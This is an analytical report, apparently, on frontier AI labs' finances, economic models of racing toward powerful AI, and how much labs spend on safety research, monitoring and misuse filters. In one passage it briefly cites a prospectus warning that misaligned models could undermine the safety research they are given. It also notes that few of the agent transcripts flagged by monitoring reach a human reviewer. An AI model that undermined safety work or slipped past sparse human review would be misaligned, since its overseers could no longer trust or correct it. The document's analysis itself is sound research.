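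At this price, Anthropic's value depends on which shares one counts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated $1.10 trillion for the shares outstanding after the sale, and $1.51 trillion including shares that Anthropic may issue to employees, Amazon and others. The larger figure is the fairer comparison with the earlier hopes, and it is about a quarter below $2 trillion.

The November valuation is still far above the $965 billion at which Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion from private investors in May. The increase came from revenue growth, as investors paid a slightly lower multiple in November. They paid about 20.5 times annualised revenue of $47 billion in May and 18.6 times annualised revenue of $81 billion in November.

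OpenAI has not yet faced this test. It also filed a confidential draft prospectus but now plans to list in 2027, according to PitchBook (2026). Until then, it depends on private investors and partners such as Oracle.

### What the share price requires

A high share price partly reflects a forecast that a lab's managers then have to meet. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%, to justify even the $965 billion valuation. If required revenue rose in proportion to value, a $1.51 trillion valuation would require revenue of $540 billion to $704 billion.

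The Financial Times reached a similar number from the compute contracts, according to EconoTimes. It treated the commitments as about $1 trillion of invested capital that should earn 20% a year after tax. That requires $200 billion of annual profit, or about $241 billion before a 17% tax. At an operating margin of 40%, Anthropic would need $602 billion of revenue, more than seven times its October rate.

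That estimate is probably too high as a test of whether the contracts pay off. The $1 trillion is rent and fees that Anthropic has agreed to pay over almost 20 years, not an investment, and the company will deduct those costs before calculating its operating margin. Requiring a 20% return on the same money therefore partly counts the compute twice. PitchBook's figure is a better guide to the pressure on the company because it starts from what shareholders paid.

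### Whether investors speed up the race or slow it down

Investors have rewarded growth. During a sell-off, they paid more than the advertised price for shares in the fastest-growing lab, and Google's funding terms refer directly to revenue. Anthropic's founders and a trust control the company, so its public shareholders have few votes. But a falling share price would still make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay employees in stock.

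Investors also limit how fast labs can build. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its suppliers cannot borrow, they may deliver capacity late, raise its price or fail to deliver it. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. Musk has an interest in saying so because he competes with those companies for Anthropic's business, but the postponed listings are consistent with his claim.

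Within the same few weeks, investors withheld money from data-centre builders and gave $117.6 billion to Anthropic, a leading lab. Anthropic had already reported holding $131 billion, so it now has about $249 billion, more than half of what it has committed to pay before 2031. It can therefore pay next year's bills without rushing out a model. The pressure on it comes from the growth that shareholders have paid for and from contracts that fall due later in the decade.

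The rationing could matter more for labs with weaker finances. OpenAI assumes in its forecasts that partners will keep financing its data centres, while a smaller lab may be unable to find anyone to build for it. That would leave fewer companies in the race without necessarily slowing the leaders.

So far the labs have shown little sign of restraint in their compute commitments. Anthropic's total rose by $5.5 billion between 2 and 10 November, after the sell-off in AI shares had begun. But contracts take many months to negotiate, and capacity takes longer to build. If money stays scarce, the labs will probably feel the effects from late 2027, when the compute they could not order in autumn 2026 would have started to arrive.

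## What economic theory predicts about racing

How much a lab wants to spend depends partly on what it expects its rivals to spend. The simplest model of this is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Several rivals compete for one prize, all of them pay whether they win or lose, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A lab that spends $10 billion while its only rival spends $30 billion has a 25% chance of winning.

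### A contest for a fixed prize

Call the prize V, one lab's spending x and the total spending X. The lab's expected profit is

expected profit = V × x ÷ X − x

An extra dollar raises the lab's chance of winning by (X − x) ÷ X². The lab keeps adding dollars until V × (X − x) ÷ X² falls to 1, because beyond that point a dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of expected prize. With n equal rivals, X is n times x, and the condition becomes

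spending per lab = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

The table applies the formula to a prize of $40 billion.

| Labs | Each lab spends ($ billion) | Total spending ($ billion) | Each lab's expected profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 26.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 30 | 2.5 |

As the number of labs rises from two to four, each spends less, but their total spending grows from half the value of the prize to three quarters. Much of this spending cancels out. Two labs that spent $1 billion each would both have a 50% chance of winning, the same as if they spent $10 billion each, but each would expect a profit of $19 billion instead of $10 billion. But if one lab spent only $1 billion, the other would maximize its expected profit by spending $5.3 billion, which would give it an 84% chance of winning.

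Halving the prize halves the spending. If the prize is the gross profit from having the leading model, $10 billion of monthly revenue for 10 months at a 40% margin gives a prize of $40 billion, and two labs spend $10 billion each. At a 20% margin, the prize is $20 billion and they spend $5 billion each. Poor unit economics should therefore weaken a race for current profit. The race also weakens, but less, when only one lab has poor margins. If the prize is worth $40 billion to one lab and $20 billion to the other, they spend $8.9 billion and $4.4 billion. The stronger lab spends less than $10 billion because its rival is easier to beat.

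A shorter tenure does not reduce annual spending. If each model leads for 5 months instead of 10, each contest is worth half as much, but there are twice as many. Two labs then spend $5 billion each every 5 months instead of $10 billion every 10, which is the same amount per year. Fast imitation does reduce spending. If open-weight copies wipe out the leader's profit after 4 months of a 10-month tenure, the prize falls to $16 billion, but the next contest still starts after 10 months.

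### When the prize lies in the future

A lab may be racing for something larger than the profit on its next model, such as a dominant position in a later market or an AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose the winner's prize is $400 billion, made up of $40 billion of current profit and a future position worth $360 billion. Two labs would each want to spend $100 billion. If margins halved, the prize would fall to $380 billion and each lab's spending to $95 billion, a cut of only 5%.

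Each lab in this example expects $20 billion of current profit and wants to spend $100 billion, so outsiders or a rich parent company must supply the other $80 billion. Current margins mainly affect which labs can afford to continue. If four labs were competing for this prize and poor margins drove two out, total spending would fall from $300 billion to $200 billion, but each survivor would raise its spending from $75 billion to $100 billion.

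Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and leaves current revenue out of the labs' payoffs. The labs in this model compete to get through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. AI speeds up the research during this period, so a lab that needs 18 months to finish takes about 15 to get halfway. When the leader finishes, a rival three months behind is only halfway through. A three-month lag loses a lab some sales today but could be decisive in such a race.

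Labs seem to care about both current income and later profits. Anthropic bases its compute orders on cautious revenue forecasts, which suggests that current income limits what it will spend. OpenAI's plan to use up $278 billion of cash by 2030 makes sense only if its investors expect much larger profits later.

### Patent races and the timing of costs

In a Tullock contest, more spending improves a lab's odds of winning but does not bring the prize any closer. In patent-race models, spending also affects how soon the prize is won. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays once, at the start, for a certain chance per year of making a discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) changes one assumption, so that firms keep paying after a fixed entry cost until one of them wins. This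 change reverses the effect of competition on each firm's spending.

The table shows the difference for a $40 billion prize, a discount rate of 10% a year and no entry cost. A lab's success rate per year is 0.2 times the square root of its spending in billions of dollars, so quadrupling its spending doubles the rate.

| | Two labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs paid at the start: spending per lab | $4.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
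| Expected time to discovery | 13.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Costs paid while racing: spending per lab | $7.9 billion a year | $11.9 billion a year |
| Expected time to discovery | 10.7 months | 4.3 months |

When labs pay the full cost at the start, an extra rival lowers each lab's chance of winning, so each lab spends less. When they pay as they go, an extra rival also shortens the time for which they pay, so each lab spends faster, both because it can afford to and because the race may end soon. In both cases, having more rivals brings the discovery forward. Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its spending reduces the other firms' chances.

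Frontier labs face both kinds of cost. Take-or-pay compute contracts resemble the upfront payment, while hiring and short-term compute resemble the ongoing payments. A lab that expects more rivals might therefore sign smaller contracts but hire more aggressively. After signing, it owes the same amount however it uses the chips, so a new rival gives it little reason to slow down.

Both models give the winner a secure prize. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) explains that the effect of competition depends on whether an inventor can keep others from using the invention. If the inventor can't, more rivals usually leave each firm with a smaller share of the market and less reason to do research. Secrecy and the cost of compute give labs some protection, but followers catch up within months, so labs are closer to this case than a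 drug company with a patent is.

Gilbert also describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that high margins can slow a company's innovation. A monopolist that earns $3 billion from its old product and would earn $5 billion from a new one gains only $2 billion by innovating, while a newcomer would gain the full $5 billion. A lab with a very profitable model therefore has less reason to replace it, unless a rival is about to take its customers anyway. Few labs can rule that out, because tenures can be as short as ten weeks.

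### Why a larger market may not have room for more labs

If entering a market costs each firm $5 billion and the firms share $60 billion of gross profit equally, 12 of them can break even. With $600 billion of gross profit, 120 can. The economist John Sutton showed that the number of firms need not grow in proportion to the market when firms can win customers by spending more on quality. He called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms choose the amount (endogenous) and cannot get the money back (sunk). As the market grows, each firm spends more to keep up, and the larger profits cover this spending instead of attracting new firms.

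Suppose, in a more decisive version of the Tullock contest, that labs divide the market's gross profit in proportion to their spending raised to the power 1.5, so a lab that spends twice as much as a rival earns 2.8 times as much. Each lab then spends 1.5 times what the earlier formula gives. With $60 billion of gross profit, three labs spend $20 billion each and just break even, and a fourth would push them all into a loss. With $600 billion, they spend $200 billion each, and the market still supports only three.

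If AI works like this, better margins will lead to larger models and little extra profit for the labs. This prediction fits Amodei's expectation that there will be three or four suppliers, but not that they will make good profits. The prediction is weaker if customers want different things, because a lab that makes a cheap or specialist model can then survive without matching the leader's budget. Gilbert makes the related point that Sutton's theory sets only a minimum level of concentration, which could be quite low.

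### A race that can end in disaster

In these models, a company can at worst waste money. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a risk of disaster that rises as teams cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

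A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, which gives

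safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. The table uses their formulas to work out the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. Having fewer teams usually helps too. But if capability matters a great deal (high µ) and teams know only their own, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others. Surprisingly, the race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival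 close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. At low µ and low enmity, however, teams that know everybody's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Enmity in the model measures how much less a company values a rival's success than its own, so it need not involve hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, points out that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because coming first is not a large advantage. If the runner-up still earns 60% of what the winner earns, enmity is 0.4, and fast imitation lowers it further.

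Later work on races between states qualifies the finding about knowledge. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may stop racing. In this model, public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost decides the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak, or whose rival is only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A strong laggard facing a very hostile rival is more worrying because it may use the technology before then.

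People may also take risks for reasons these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all influenced how unsafely they played, so their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. A simple game played by volunteers is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but the result suggests that a lab could cut corners before it has a financial reason to.

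### Models with resources, profits and compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total over more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. If the number of companies exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

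Suppose a rival will build a dangerous AI whatever a lab does, with a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost the lab $500 billion. If the lab stays out, its expected loss is $100 billion. If it joins, it has an even chance of a $60 billion prize, worth $30 billion on average, but it raises the chance of disaster to 22%, which adds $10 billion to its expected loss. Joining therefore reduces the expected loss to $80 billion, though the lab would lose nothing if nobody built the AI. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar result by treating a lab's investment as a financial option, and argues that only making labs bear the cost of ruin can stop such a race.

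In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always make companies faster, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few, each can use extra money to improve safety as well as speed, but when there are many, extra money makes the race more dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies earn profits while they race. Each company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only while the best AI is ahead of safety research. If the yearly risk during that time is constant, the result depends on two thresholds:

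lower threshold = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g) × α

Below the lower threshold, companies that are level with each other cannot sustain a slowdown. Between the two thresholds, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the upper threshold, constant racing is no longer worthwhile, while keeping pace with safety research can last.

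If α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is a half, the thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. If better models affected profits twice as strongly, the thresholds would be 10% and 20%, so the companies would race at higher levels of danger. The level of profit has no effect on the thresholds, because a company that earns twice as much gains twice as much from progress and loses twice as much in a disaster. In this model, a lab's incentive to race depends on how much more a better AI would earn, which is hard to infer from its current margin alone.

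Gan's model covers three labs that share the risk of catastrophe. It gives the following results.

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, a head start worth half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, a head start worth nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
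| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab speeds up because doing so improves its odds of winning the prize, and because it counts only a third of the danger it adds. The prize matters more in this example, but that depends heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest for the prize explains about 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main case. The table is therefore better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size.

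### How unit economics enter each model

The table shows how three changes would affect labs in each model. If a model does not include margins or lags directly, its entry is based on the part of the model they would change.

| Model | Higher current margin | Longer tenure or slower imitation | More capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | More spending | More per model, but a longer tenure adds nothing per year | More spending by labs that were short of money |
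| Patent races | More spending | More spending | More labs can enter or keep going |
| Endogenous sunk costs | More spending per lab | More spending per lab | Little room for extra labs |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No effect | Less safety | Not in the model |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Only through the money it provides | More reason to be first | More speed, and more safety if labs are few |
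| Fudenberg and Koh | No effect | Racing at higher levels of danger | Less racing, if it makes labs more patient |
| Gan | No effect | More speed | More speed, if it buys more compute |

The economic models' predictions are most consistent on imitation. If rivals can quickly copy a leader's advances, being first is worth less and labs have less reason to hurry. In Gan's extreme case, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and they all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open-weight releases come months late and leave out much of the research, so they remove only part of the incentive to hurry.

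The models make different predictions about the effect of margins because they define the prize differently. In the contest and patent-race models, current profit can be the prize, so higher margins lead to more spending. The models that include a possible disaster either rescale payoffs so that profit cancels out or omit profit entirely, so the current margin has no direct effect.

Capital makes labs faster in most of the economic models, but its effect on danger is less clear. A lab that is short of money may care mostly about the next few quarters, and Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of impatience favours racing when the danger grows over time. More money can therefore also make it easier for a lab to wait.

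### More than one winner

A model with a single prize overstates the pressure on labs to spend if the runner-up also does well. Suppose the winner of a two-lab Tullock contest gets $40 billion and the loser gets $30 billion. The labs are then competing for the $10 billion difference, and each spends $2.5 billion, compared with $10 billion if the loser got nothing. The current market looks more like this than like a winner-take-all contest, since about half of the American businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both, and open-weight models trail the best closed models by months.

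*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that the same could be true of much more advanced AI, since others could copy, steal or independently discover it. The argument is weaker if AI speeds up its own development as sharply as in Gan's model, because a small lead could then grow large before anyone copied the leading AI.

Having several winners would also create a different danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, while in Gan's model, any lab's AI can. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, the total risk in Gan's examples rises as labs join, even when each lab slows down. Fast imitation may therefore weaken the race but increase the number of dangerous systems.

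### Safety that does not slow a lab down

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, so every precaution makes the team less likely to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off in practice, where a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. But some customers pay for safer, more reliable models.

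The formula can allow for this. If each unit of safety restores half of the score it takes away, a team gains only half as much by cutting corners and chooses twice as much safety, up to the maximum. For five teams with µ and enmity both equal to 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. This applies only to safety that customers notice. They can tell whether a model often deletes their files, but not whether it would help to prevent a rare catastrophe.

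Better safety research may also encourage labs to go faster. In one of Gan's examples, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. Because they speed up in response, the chance falls only to 66%.

### Agreements between rivals

Most of these models assume that labs cannot make binding agreements. Fudenberg and Koh show that an agreement may not need a court to enforce it. Two labs can keep pace with safety research because each knows that if it goes faster, the other will start racing. This works only if both would rather keep pace forever than race forever, and if each can see what the other is doing. A lab that can hide a new model until it goes on sale can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the slowdown ends if this delay is long enough.

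In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never restart, and the timing of information matters even more. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, one stopping can lead the other to stop, and the race ends at a definite point. If each learns this only after a long delay, each would rather stop second, and both may go on until disaster strikes. If they also doubt each other's rationality enough, this is the only outcome. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can be harmful, but knowing that a rival has stopped is different, because a company then gives up less by stopping too.

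A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small.

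The models differ on what one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' work, rivals should slow down too if the lab's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In Gan's main example, one lab cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set for all three labs, and its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

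Six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it could make development safer without slowing it, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. A rule that did limit speed would have to comply with competition law, under which agreements between rivals are suspect, and would need a way to detect a lab secretly training a stronger model.

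## How much the labs spend on safety

No frontier lab publishes a yearly total for its spending on safety. The most informative public figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one week of July 2026. Figures for other labs are older, narrower or missing. Any total would also depend on which work the lab counted as safety.

### What counts as safety

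Safety research includes alignment, which is getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend, and interpretability, which is studying a model's internal calculations to explain its answers. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. After the release, filters check requests and answers for misuse, such as help with weapons. Labs also pay for security to prevent theft of the model's parameters, and some let outside evaluators check their claims.

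Much safety work would be worth doing for commercial reasons alone. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without paying for its development, so a lab would guard them even if the model were harmless. If a lab spends $100 million on research computing, including $6 million on work that only improves safety and $10 million on work that improves both safety and capability, it can report a safety share of 6% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the work that does both.

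In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of capability research for rules that would limit it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as safety. A lab that wants to look careful has a reason to count borderline work as safety instead.

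Outside evaluation is hard to price because much of the burden on the lab is staff time and the risk of revealing secrets. In autumn 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

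### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's announcement, explains that the figure excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing for misuse filters.

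If Anthropic spent $6.5 billion on research computing in the third quarter, as its reported gross margin suggests, the 6% share for safety research would be about $390 million, or 2.3% of its revenue. This estimate assumes that the week in July was typical and that Anthropic's definition of research computing matches the one behind the $6.5 billion. It leaves out researchers' pay, which may be a large part of the cost, since Anthropic says safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model.

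Safety research can take little computing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task in 800 agent-hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. A lab could run more than 20,000 projects of that size on $390 million, although few safety problems are likely to be as easy to score. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they carry out. Automated research may therefore require more human checking.

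Human review is already scarce. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A measure of safety spending that counted only computing would miss any effort to have people review more transcripts.

Counting misuse filters as safety spending could change the total a good deal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of the kind of report they want labs to publish. The lab in it uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for misuse filters. The other research is about 6% of all research, close to Anthropic's share, and including the filters doubles the safety total. But those filters add about 21% to the computing used to serve customers. The filters described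 below need much less, so they would take about 0.2% of the lab's computing and barely affect the safety total.

Better figures are possible, because a lab's computing is easier to check than its intentions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September announcement that introduced the measure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that every frontier lab report how it uses its computing and that auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to look for hidden data centres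 as well as check the stated shares, since a lab could otherwise report on only some of its chips.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring labs to reserve a minimum share of their computing for safety research. Labs would publish nearly all the code and results produced with that computing. A lab that used it for capability research would be giving its discoveries to rivals, so auditors would not have to settle every dispute about what counts as safety research.

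### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to finding ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

The pledge does not define how to measure the computing or how anyone would verify it, as ConductAtlas notes. According to Quartz, one person familiar with the team said OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. For a company with $1 billion of computing a year, the four-year total would be $800 million at 20% and $200 million at 5%. The pledge also covered only computing secured by mid-2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing as the company grew. If computing tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount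 would be about 7% of the 2024 amount and 2% of the 2025 amount.

About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that percentage uses the same base as the pledge, the team received less than the roughly 4% it was due in its ten months even under the lenient reading. These accounts come largely from unnamed people, and OpenAI has not published its own number.

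OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. These departures were a serious loss of experience, but they don't show how many people still worked on safety, because OpenAI could have hired or reassigned others.

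OpenAI does not appear to have set another numerical target since. The White House accord it signed in September 2026 covers what a lab does but not how much it spends.

### What a misuse filter costs

Misuse filters raise the computing cost of each answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes Anthropic's first such system, in which separate models check users' requests and Claude's replies. The researchers counted the tokens that each checking model would read and write for 1,000 random exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, and estimated that the filters add 23.7% to computing. The filters also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more refusals per 10,000 requests.

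*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor, acknowledges that cost and refusals limited how widely the first system could be used. According to the paper's abstract, the new design saves money by using cheap classifiers to screen all traffic and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. For example, if the cheap check adds 0.5% to the cost of an answer, the full check adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges need the full check, the average overhead is 0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%.

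The lightweight check can also reuse calculations the main model has already made. Using a small Claude model to check a larger one adds an overhead of about 25%, and Anthropic found that reusing calculations could cut that overhead sharply with little loss of accuracy on test prompts. The final version of the successor needs about 3.5% as much computing as the first filters, which had an overhead of 23.7%, so its own overhead works out to about 0.8%.

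If a filter runs on every answer and the lab keeps its prices the same, the new margin is

margin with filter = 1 − inference share of revenue × (1 + overhead)

A lab with a gross margin of 40% spends 60% of its revenue on inference. A 20% overhead on inference raises that spending to 72% of revenue and cuts the margin to 28%. A 1% overhead raises it to 60.6% and leaves a margin of 39.4%.

| Filter's overhead | 40% margin becomes | Gross profit lost | 80% margin becomes | Gross profit lost |
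|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 25.8% | 36% | 75.3% | 6% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 30% | 76.0% | 5% |
| 1% | 39.4% | 1.5% | 79.8% | 0.25% |

For the invented lab with $10 billion of revenue, the 20% filter costs $1.2 billion a year and the 1% filter costs $60 million. The 20% filter would also lengthen a model's payback time from 10 months to more than 14. In this case, better engineering removed most of the commercial advantage of skipping the filter. A rival that skipped the 20% filter would have an extra 12 percentage points of margin to spend on price cuts or research, compared with 0.6 points for skipping the 1% filter.

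### Whether thin margins squeeze safety

Low margins could reduce spending on safety because a lab that is short of money would cut whatever will not bring in revenue soon, and research on the risks of future models fits that description better than sales staff or the next training run. The table supports this argument in the case of expensive filters, which take six times as large a share of gross profit from a lab with a 40% margin as from one with an 80% margin.

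OpenAI's refusals to give its Superalignment team more computing also seem to reflect its priorities more than its margin. The company lost money in 2024 even before research costs, but it spent $1.1 billion on marketing that year. Raising a team's share of research computing by one percentage point would have cost about $50 million, which OpenAI could have afforded. Chips may have been scarcer than cash, though.

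When chips are scarce, a high margin can make safety research more expensive. At an 80% margin, each dollar spent on computing for customers brings in $5 of revenue, compared with $1.67 at 40%. If Anthropic had doubled its safety computing in the third quarter by taking $390 million of capacity from customers, it would have lost almost $2 billion of sales and still paid the same amount for compute. If it had taken the capacity from capability research instead, it would have lost no sales that quarter but might have delayed its next model. If it could have bought the extra capacity at its average price, it would have spent only $390 million.

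*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. It takes a regulator's point of view and counts the services that customers lose. If finishing the frontier model would greatly improve those services, customers lose more when the computing comes from capability research, because slower research delays the improvement. In Gan's main example, moving computing from customers to safety research, most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With a lower starting risk, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. Under the best rule tested, also cutting capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest a conflict, since a regulator might prefer to take computing from customers, while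 a lab with high margins would lose the most revenue that way.

### The business case for safety

The opposing argument is that customers, insurers and courts make safety profitable. Anthropic has a clear reason to believe this, because it sells mainly to businesses. A Fortune profile of the company, under the heading "Safety leads to sales", connects its alignment and interpretability research with problems that worry business customers, including hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the model reads. A bank that lets a model handle its customers' accounts would plausibly pay more for one that resists both.

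Anthropic's limits on military use show that caution can also reduce sales. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. According to Nolan, the company tells investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its revenue still grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so any loss was small compared with the growth in demand.

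Insurers could in principle reward safety by charging careful labs lower premiums, but they cannot properly price a risk that they cannot cover. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Liability has a similar limit. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could cause an accident that did $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowered the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion to society. It would be worth only $1.5 billion to the shareholders, who cannot lose more than the company is worth. They would therefore have no financial reason to pay $2 billion for it.

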